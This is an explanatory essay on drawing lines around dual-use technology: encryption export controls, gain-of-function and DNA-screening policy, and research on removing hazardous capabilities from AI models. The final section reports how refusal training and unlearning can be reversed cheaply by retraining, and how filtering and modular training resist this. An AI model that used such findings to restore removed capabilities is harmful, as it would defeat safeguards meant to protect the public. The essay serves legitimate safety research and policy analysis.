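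The courts threatened the limit but did not end it. The government allowed exports of hash functions, which check whether data has changed. Daniel Bernstein wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into an encryption tool. Officials would not let him export it, so he sued in 1995. The next year a federal judge held that source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the government could not make Bernstein get a licence before publishing his code. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion".

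The appeal court withdrew that opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. By then the government had announced that it would lift most of the limits. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports that the rehearing never happened, because the government relaxed its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. A similar case brought by the law professor Peter Junger left a more durable precedent. Junger told LinuxSecurity that it became the leading decision on whether the constitution protects computer programs as speech. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure for change, but the legal arguments were about publishing source code, and most customers bought finished products.

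### Why key escrow failed too

Key escrow looked like a better way than key-length limits to separate harmful uses from lawful ones. Everyone would get strong encryption, and the government would keep copies of the keys, which the police could use only with a court order. Access to a message would depend on legal authority instead of the strength of the key.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that two government agencies would each hold part of the chip's key, so neither could decrypt a call alone. Almost all the written comments opposed the plan. The government adopted it in 1994 for its own sensitive calls and left it voluntary for everyone else.

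That year Matt Blaze found a way around it. Each encrypted call included a block of data that the police would need to recover the key, and the chip tested this block with a checksum only 16 bits long. Because there were only 65,536 possible checksums, a user could easily find a false block that the chip would accept by trying random ones. The user would then keep the strong encryption while making the stored key useless to the police.

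*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" for Clipper. But the government kept promoting escrow for about three more years, in versions that let private companies hold the keys. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the debate and concluded that commercial objections were decisive. American companies argued that foreign customers would refuse products if the US government could get a key to them. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support escrow, and the European Commission rejected it.

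Eleven people's memories from more than 20 years earlier are fairly weak evidence. One of them, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the court rulings and public concern about privacy had mattered more. The commercial explanation still fits the timing better than Blaze's discovery does.

Escrow also had a problem that better engineering could not fix. Criminals could avoid a voluntary system by choosing another product. A compulsory system would have caught more of them but exposed every lawful user to the theft or abuse of stored keys. A 1997 technical study quoted by Jarvis and Martin warned of "substantial sacrifices in security". American law also could not have forced foreign programmers to take part.

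### The case that the limits worked

The export limits look more successful if their purpose was only to delay strong encryption. The National Research Council understood delay to be one of their two main aims, and senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run. The council concluded that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. Most people would not bother to use a separate encryption program. Several of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees remembered PGP as far too difficult for ordinary users.

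Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency would have been content if only individuals and small companies wrote encryption programs, because it expected them to make mistakes it could exploit. On this view, the hundreds of foreign products found by a survey mattered less than the encryption that large companies put in software used by millions of people. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 around the world with 40-bit encryption as the default.

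It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the controls. The National Research Council noted that few Americans used encryption either, so some of the delay abroad may have come from a lack of interest in security, although the export rules also weakened the products Americans used. Major powers had their own ciphers, so the intelligence benefits must have come mostly from less capable targets. Outsiders cannot weigh those benefits against the harm without seeing what the intelligence agencies learned. The limits probably gave the agencies several years of easier interception, but they also left honest users exposed to anyone else with a fast enough computer.

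### The rules and weak settings that remained

The government kept some controls after January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists a review before sale, reports after export, and a licensing process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". American rules still appear to work in much the same way in 2026, with less paperwork for most consumer products. A key longer than 56 bits can still bring a product under the rules, but the exporter usually has to go through a review or file a report instead of weakening the product.

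The old limits did more lasting damage through the software written to comply with them. The 1992 arrangement restricted both the secret key and the public keys that programs use to agree on it. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys because attackers know mathematical shortcuts for breaking them, but the arrangement capped them at 512 bits. Web software still supported these 512-bit settings in 2015, 15 years after American law had stopped requiring them, and that support made the flaws known as FREAK and Logjam possible.

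FREAK worked because some browsers accepted a weak export key they had not requested. Many websites also reused their export keys, so breaking a site's key once could expose many of its visitors.

Logjam exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, so it worked even if the browser was not faulty. Many websites used the same 512-bit prime number to agree on keys. After about a week of calculation on that number, an attacker could break each new connection that used it in about a minute.

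## Why is it hard to draw a line through dangerous pathogen research?

The most dangerous product of pathogen research, like encryption software, is often information that anyone can copy. A government can dilute enriched uranium or burn a stock of nerve agent, but it cannot recall a scientific paper after thousands of people have read it.

The most disputed work is "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists alter an infectious agent in ways that make it better at causing disease, spreading or infecting new species. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives the usual reasons for doing it: predicting how viruses will evolve, designing vaccines and preparing other defences against an outbreak. If a laboratory published what would allow a bird virus to spread between people, health officials could look for warning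 signs in poultry and order a vaccine early, but someone planning an attack could also learn from the paper.

A purpose test like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't help much, because almost everyone who does this research has a peaceful purpose. It also doesn't prevent accidents, and an escaped virus spreads just as easily if the person who made it was working on a vaccine. Governments have therefore looked for other ways to draw the line, and in 2011 American officials tried to restrict what was published.

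### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of medical research, had supported both projects.

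The government asked a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to read the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended for the first time that journals withhold details of research, asking *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. Its members thought that an H5N1 virus able to spread between people could cause a catastrophe, and that most readers could learn what they needed from the conclusions.

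Many flu researchers disagreed. Laboratory scientists in countries where H5N1 was circulating in poultry wanted the details so they could recognise a dangerous strain. The findings were also already getting out, since Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta that September. In January 2012 researchers voluntarily halted this kind of work to allow time for debate. The halt lasted a year, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

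The board's compromise depended on giving the full papers only to people who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting in February, attended mostly by flu specialists, concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The Dutch government meanwhile made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his final manuscript abroad, treating a scientific paper much as the United States had treated encryption software.

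In March 2012 the board considered revised papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority thought the new versions would not immediately enable misuse, and they had heard new evidence that the details could help with surveillance. Fouchier had also clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had chosen the speakers to produce the result they wanted. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

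The board reversed its position partly because of new facts about the viruses and partly because it had no way to share the details selectively. It had to choose between publishing them in full and withholding them from everyone, including the people watching for an outbreak. By then the laboratories had already done the experiments and taken whatever risk of an accident they involved. Deciding before the experiments would avoid both problems, but nobody knows for certain at that stage what an experiment will find.

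### Lists, outcomes and a pause

Most American rules since then have applied when a scientist seeks federal money. The table compares them with the older controls on named pathogens.

| Rule | Marker | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules, from the 1990s | Named pathogens and toxins | Anyone holding a listed agent | New agents, and most questions about the experiment itself |
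| 2012 policy | 15 named agents and 7 outcomes | Work like the H5N1 experiments | Coronaviruses |
| 2014 funding pause | Three kinds of virus and an expected increase in danger | 21 projects, of which 10 later resumed | All other pathogens |
| 2017 framework | An enhanced pathogen likely to be both very contagious and very harmful | 3 projects in about five years | Contagious pathogens with low fatality rates |
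| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, and pandemic potential | Unknown, because its replacement was ordered almost at once | Most privately funded work |
| 2025 order and 2026 policy | 7 outcomes in any agent, with serious consequences | 40 projects suspended in 2025 | Most work at institutions without federal funding |

A list of agents is easy to apply because a laboratory knows which agents it holds. Under the select agent rules, public and private laboratories must register before they can hold a listed pathogen, and their staff must pass security checks. But like the chemical weapons schedules, a list cannot include an agent that nobody has made or noticed yet.

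The 2012 policy required a special review if a project used one of 15 listed agents and scientists expected one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent easier to spread or resistant to treatment. This kept the number of reviews down, but the list included no coronaviruses, even though the SARS coronavirus had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003.

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents with anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the government paused funding for work that scientists could expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later decided that ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, were worth continuing and let them resume.

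The 2017 framework ended the pause and sent the riskiest proposals to a committee at the US health department. It covered only projects "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen that would probably be both highly contagious and highly virulent, and the committee saw only the projects that the funding agency referred to it. By the end of 2022, the committee had reviewed three projects.

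Three might be the right number if very few laboratories do such work. Outsiders could not tell, because the committee met in private and the department had not set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", as the GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2023. NIH had also judged that a grant for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. The requirement for high virulence looked especially doubtful after Covid-19, which kills a small share of the people it infects but infects very many. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the advisory board's draft proposals would extend reviews to pathogens with lower fatality rates.

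The government adopted much of that advice in May 2024. Its new policy covered more agents and applied the strictest review to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". The government chose that term because "gain of function" had become too vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The policy was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pressed for tighter rules since the H5N1 dispute, gave it an A minus in Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the public would learn about risky projects.

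The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, but there was no time to find out how well it worked, because the day before, President Trump had signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research until a new policy was ready.

### The policy of July 2026

U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is the replacement. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research in two parts, and a project must meet both. The work must aim at, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes in a biological agent:

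- more harmful consequences
- disruption of immunity or of a vaccine's effect
- resistance to prevention or treatment, or the ability to escape detection
- greater stability or ability to spread
- a change in the hosts or tissues it can infect
- greater susceptibility in the people, animals or plants exposed to it
- the revival of an eradicated or extinct agent

The work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

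The seven outcomes are nearly the same as those of 2012, but the government has removed the list of agents and replaced a review with a ban on funding. The 2012 wording exempted work that weakened immunity or a vaccine if it had a clinical or agricultural justification. The new definition has no such exemption, though officials are asked in a footnote to weigh a project's dangers against its contribution to medical defences. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

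An experiment that falls just short of the ban but could still produce one of the outcomes and serious consequences counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and goes to a new independent review body. The government can fund it only if the scientists change the plan so that it stays outside the banned category. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", more than a remote technical possibility. Whether a project needs review or cannot have federal money depends on this likelihood and on what counts as a "substantial risk", and the policy puts no number on either.

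Scientists must assess their own proposals and confirm the result in writing. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared harmless. If an experiment unexpectedly enters the banned category, the scientist must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years if such an experiment is not recognised and reported.

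The policy is in force, but parts of the system for carrying it out may not be in place. It gives agencies two different deadlines for publishing detailed guidance, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027, and it is unclear whether any agency has met the earlier one. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Banning privately funded work would require a new law, although institutions that receive federal life-science funding must already report such work every year.

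### What the two sides fear

Virologists who object to broad definitions point out that several of the seven outcomes describe ordinary medical research. Antibiotic developers need to know how bacteria become resistant to their drugs, and researchers studying why a vaccine fails have to study pathogens that escape it. The second half of the definition should exempt most of this work, but only if reviewers apply it before they stop a project.

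The suspensions of 2025 suggest that a rule meant to keep research from causing a pandemic can also stop a good deal of research that is unlikely to cause one. NIH halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translation of a news story in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider it likely to start a dangerous new outbreak. NIH also stopped some antibody studies that did not involve working directly with pathogens. A more resistant strain of tuberculosis could do harm, however, so not every suspension was unreasonable.

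The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says that shutting down such broad categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, objects that researchers often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it. Her objection applies to any rule based on outcomes. Because results are uncertain and the penalties are harsh, a cautious university might steer its scientists away from anything that could be misread, and a count of suspensions would not include those abandoned projects.

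Critics of narrow definitions fear that reviewers will approve almost everything. Their best evidence is the 2017 framework, which let funding agencies decide which of their own projects looked risky enough to send to the committee. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) called for a "policy reset". The new independent body addresses part of this criticism, but it still depends heavily on scientists and agencies to flag the right proposals.

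Lipsitch belongs to this camp, but even he doubts the new wording. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* he says that the ways officials could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Earlier counts support his doubt. One set of officials found three projects worth a special review in about five years, and another found 40 to suspend within months. The difference came more from changes in the rules and in the people applying them than from changes in the research.

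A much larger disagreement about risk underlies the argument over definitions. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, also a co-author of Pannu's, estimated that each year of work on dangerous, contagious flu in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible death toll and got 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that, with the precautions in his laboratory, its work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

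These estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby based theirs on recorded infections in American high-security laboratories, some of which may have been less careful than Fouchier's. Fouchier assumed that several layers of protection would almost never fail together, which seems too optimistic for any place run by people. The two sides disagree about what Anderljung and Hazell call the value ratio, the harm from misuse or accident compared with the benefit of lawful work. If Lipsitch is roughly right, stopping twenty tuberculosis studies to prevent one really dangerous experiment could be worthwhile, though a better marker would spare the twenty. If Fouchier is right, the rule has almost no accident risk to reduce, and the case for it has to rest on deliberate misuse.

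### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A clearer line may be possible at the point where people need physical materials to use what they know. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a company can check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. It doesn't have to judge whether an experiment is wise or predict its result.

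The burden on lawful users can also be small. Most orders have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens, and an order that matches one need only lead to questions about the customer and the project. A vaccine laboratory with a good reason to order a sequence from a dangerous virus can still get it, so when misuse is rare, this kind of second check does far less damage than refusal.

US screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The government then made screening a condition of federal research funding, as described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but the May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace those rules too. The new policy was issued on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

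NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders above a short minimum length, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also require benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test suppliers by posing as a difficult customer.

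*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He was less sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gronvall, whom 王 also quotes, considers screening necessary but would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural outbreaks too.

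The policy's biggest gap is that it does not bind privately funded buyers or the companies that serve only them. Suppliers that screen carefully therefore have to compete with cheaper rivals that avoid the expense. This helps explain why large American DNA companies, unlike the software companies that fought the encryption rules, want a law covering the whole market.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write such rules. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in supporting compulsory screening. Congress has not yet passed a bill. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis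 screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

Screening still relies on a list, so it works best for sequences that scientists already know to be dangerous. NTI wants Congress to let NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences as well. The funder Sentinel Bio wants 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, without making DNA expensive or slow to obtain for honest customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) also calls for enough secrecy that a bad actor cannot tell which suppliers are careless. Even suppliers that met all these targets could only make misuse harder. They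 would not see pathogens that a laboratory already holds or takes from nature, so screening cannot replace rules on research.

### Bacteria that nobody has made

Scientists proposed another fairly clear line in December 2024, this time before anyone had made the dangerous organism, a mirror bacterium. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. The amino acids in proteins are almost all "left-handed", for example, and the sugars in DNA are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would be a cell built from the opposite forms.

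In an article in *Science*, 38 researchers warned that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, might escape many of the body's defences, because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The researchers thought making one was probably at least a decade away. They proposed that nobody try, and that funders not support attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe.

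The 38 scientists did not want to stop work on mirror-image molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, whereas a mirror bacterium could, and that difference is much easier to describe than the difference between a useful flu experiment and a reckless one. Nearly all the foreseeable benefits come from the molecules. Nobody has a business or a career that depends on owning mirror bacteria, although some of the 38 had worked towards creating mirror cells before they became worried about the risk.

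The July 2026 policy draws the line in much the same place. A footnote counts creating mirror organisms as "enhancing the harmful consequences" of an agent, so the federal government will not fund it. As 虎嗅网 reports, no government has passed a law against the research, and some scientists think a ban is premature. They can argue that the danger is theoretical because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, but getting that evidence would require making one.

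The line will be harder to maintain as the science advances. Better tools for making large mirror molecules would help drug developers, but could also make it easier to build a living mirror cell. Funders will then have to decide how far short of a cell the research should stop. They have perhaps ten years to decide while almost nobody would lose from the decision. Regulators of flu research and encryption never had that advantage.

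## Can dangerous capabilities be removed from an AI model while the rest is kept?

AI developers can keep some specialised knowledge out of a small language model with little loss of other abilities, mainly by leaving it out of training. They have had much less success removing knowledge after training. No one has clearly shown that either approach works for a skill such as hacking, which relies on abilities that most users want. The aim is similar to that of engineers who converted research reactors, replacing the weapon-grade fuel while keeping the reactors useful.

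### Why a model cannot simply delete a subject

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The calculation depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. During training, the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of documents, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely.

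Each adjustment can change almost all the weights, so what the model learns from a paper about a dangerous virus is not stored separately. The same weights also help the model write about vaccines, biochemistry and everything else. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons for this overlap. Harmful and harmless texts on a subject share a vocabulary, the early stages of the calculation handle general concepts that both need, and a network represents so many features that each part serves several purposes.

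Developers usually deal with dangerous requests by training the finished model to refuse them, which can leave the underlying knowledge in place. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, demonstrated this by training two models to refuse harmless geography questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Both models refused all 159 test questions. But when given several options to choose from, they still picked the right answer about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the original model.

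The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also screen requests and block answers, but it cannot do this for a downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model can retrain it, though they have less to recover if it never had the dangerous ability.

### Unlearning

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. The simplest method runs training in reverse on unwanted text, so the model becomes less likely to produce it, while training normally on text the developer wants to keep. Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and is meant to leave that activity unchanged for other text.

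Proud and Fram tried to remove a harmless skill, programming in Perl, from a model with 8 billion weights while keeping its ability to program in Python and Bash. When they applied RMU to every layer of the model, Perl ability declined slowly and then collapsed. In one run, the share of problems solved fell from 46 to 11 per cent in six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment.

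They then tried stopping five new runs once the model had lost enough Perl ability, but three of them damaged Bash too much before that point. They added Bash to the protected material, but all five of the next runs still damaged it. When they changed only one layer, all five runs removed more than half of the model's Perl ability and stayed within the limits on other damage. But after retraining on just eight examples, each model regained at least half of the Perl ability it had lost.

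Earlier experiments were similarly discouraging. In research described by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*, fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still counts unlearning as a way to make models substantially safer, though with the loss of some beneficial uses. That view is reasonable when the developer doesn't release the model's weights, since outsiders then have less opportunity to retrain it.

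### Leaving hazardous text out of training

Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They wanted the models to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and used less dangerous facts about virology, genetics and related subjects as a stand-in for that knowledge.

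The filter had two stages. A keyword search checked every training document for terms drawn from 24,453 documents on those subjects, and about 92 per cent passed. A small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then examine the rest. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

The keyword search was rather too broad. It flagged 9.4 per cent of the documents in the last phase of training, and nearly half of those passed the second stage as acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model without any of the flagged documents, and another with the acceptable ones restored in the last phase.

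In one format of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The models also resisted retraining on up to 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand.

Filtering whole documents discards the harmless parts of those it removes and can miss a hazardous sentence in an otherwise harmless page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the related subject they wanted to keep. One version let the model read the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. A stricter version replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

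They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With the stricter filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology but none that they could detect in other subjects.

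When Rathi and Radford made the filter slightly less accurate by deliberately mislabelling a few more tokens, filtering became much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but that removed more harmless text and reduced the model's performance in all areas.

Token filtering was also more durable than unlearning. At the largest size, a token-filtered model needed 13 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined the two approaches by filtering out medical text and training the model against it at intervals. A model with 1 billion weights then needed over 20 times as much retraining text to catch up as it did after filtering alone.

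### Biology models without viruses

Some of the most useful AI models in biology work with proteins or DNA instead of ordinary language, and their developers already filter training data for safety. Developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from the training data for the DNA model Evo 2. They also left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the protein model ESM3-open.

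*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares protein models trained with and without viral proteins in their data. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At the largest sizes, those trained without viral proteins were clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but their performance on other proteins hardly changed.

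The loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it was in the family that includes HIV, and nine tests on the family that includes influenza showed almost none. Filtering tended to have the most effect on the families that the unfiltered model handled best, so that model may have had little ability with influenza to begin with. Whatever the reason, a developer could not rely on the average loss to show that a filter had worked for the virus of most concern.

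Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance with at most about $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would also cost less than $100 for someone with suitable text and the skill to use it. Filtering is much more durable than unlearning, but at these model sizes the main obstacle to reversing it is getting the data and expertise rather than paying for the computing.

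### Putting each subject in a removable module

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer who wanted to offer virology abilities to vaccine researchers and cybersecurity abilities to network defenders would have to train a separate model for each group. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM.

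A GRAM model has a large shared core and a small module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both active, but the training algorithm always adjusts the module and adjusts the core only about half the time. As a result, much of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. On ordinary text, the algorithm always adjusts the core. For about a fifth of that text, it also switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer can switch off any module or delete it before releasing the weights.

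Roland and colleagues tested four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With four modules, one training run provides 16 combinations, which would take 16 runs with filtering. In the five combinations they compared directly, GRAM nearly matched filtering with a fifth of the training compute. A simpler method, training a small add-on for each subject after the core was finished, did about as well until several add-ons were active together.

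They measured performance with a compute ratio, which compares a modified model with an ordinary one trained on all the data:

The compute ratio is the training compute the ordinary model needed to predict a subject's text as well as the modified model does, divided by the compute used in the ordinary model's full training.

A ratio near 1 means the modified model has kept its ability in the subject, and a lower ratio means it has lost more. In a preliminary test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines when their module was off. It predicted those stories as well as the ordinary model would have 61% of the way through its training. A model trained without the deadline stories scored 0.65. GRAM scored 0.99 on stories about aliens, whose module was on.

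GRAM did particularly well when much of the data had no labels. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training text, so a filter would miss half the sensitive material. The ratio for the unwanted subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. The researchers suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. This could be a major advantage, because nobody can label a large training set perfectly.

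They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models got larger, GRAM's performance on the unwanted subjects fell further behind the ordinary model's, while its general performance stayed close. They ran the two largest sizes only once, so those results are less certain.

The retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of the amount in the test by O'Brien and colleagues. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did and much better than unlearning, but Roland and colleagues expect that more retraining would recover some of the lost ability. The test also used the same amount of text for every model size, which made it weaker for the larger models because they had trained on far more data.

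### What prediction scores leave out

The GRAM results rely on a measure called loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.69 if the probability is one half and 1.39 if it is one quarter.

Compute ratios can make small differences in loss look large, because loss falls more slowly as training goes on. If ten times as much training cuts the loss by a fifth, for example, a ratio of 0.61 means a loss only about 5 per cent higher than the ordinary model's.

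Low loss on virology papers shows that a model is familiar with their vocabulary, facts and style. It often goes with better performance on practical tasks, but it does not show that the model could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed. A model with high loss might still reason its way to a fact or find it in a document. A similar rise in loss can also leave models with very different abilities. In Proud and Fram's Perl experiments, two unlearning methods reduced the probability of correct code by roughly the same amount, but one destroyed 76 to 93 per cent of the model's ability to write working programs and the other only 8 to 15 per cent.

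Exam questions are a more direct test, but they can also mislead. In the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Even the improved test measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

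### Why hacking may be harder to remove than virology

Few everyday tasks need specialised virology. A model can draft a contract or debug a website without information on which mutations help a flu virus spread, so leaving such facts out does not affect most users. Hacking relies much more on programming, a skill that many users want. A person looking for a weakness in software has to read the code, work out what it does and test it, whether they intend to repair the weakness or exploit it.

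The experiments on biology fit this account fairly well, since models trained without the sensitive material kept their other abilities. The evidence on cybersecurity is less encouraging, though it comes mostly from unlearning. Ronchetti's method tries to protect harmless knowledge by changing only the parts of a model's internal activity that harmless questions use least. In one model, it cut the share of harmful requests answered from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, but the score on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 49 to 48 per cent (guessing would score 25 per cent). In another model, that score fell from 38 to 28 per cent, but the score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 52 to 32 per cent.

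Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, found a similar problem across more subjects. They paired harmful and harmless uses of 68 concepts, most commonly from cybersecurity, and scored each model by subtracting its harmfulness on the harmful requests from its helpfulness on the harmless ones. On one model, the best of four unlearning methods scored 0.31, compared with 0.62 for a version that had never trained on the harmful examples. However, the concepts easiest to separate in one model were sometimes among the hardest in another, so these results do not support a fixed ranking of subjects by how easily they can be separated.

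GRAM isolated cybersecurity as well as virology, so it seems to be a counterexample. But its cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned general programming. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting those papers. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the removal also made the model worse at finding weaknesses in software, and they warn that wanted and unwanted abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap heavily.

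That test would be the most useful one to run next. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as closely linked abilities and says the value of filtering for them is still unknown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes more generally that researchers do not yet understand for which kinds of capabilities filtering works. Filtering is plausibly easier in biology, but researchers have also studied it much more in biology and medicine than in cybersecurity.

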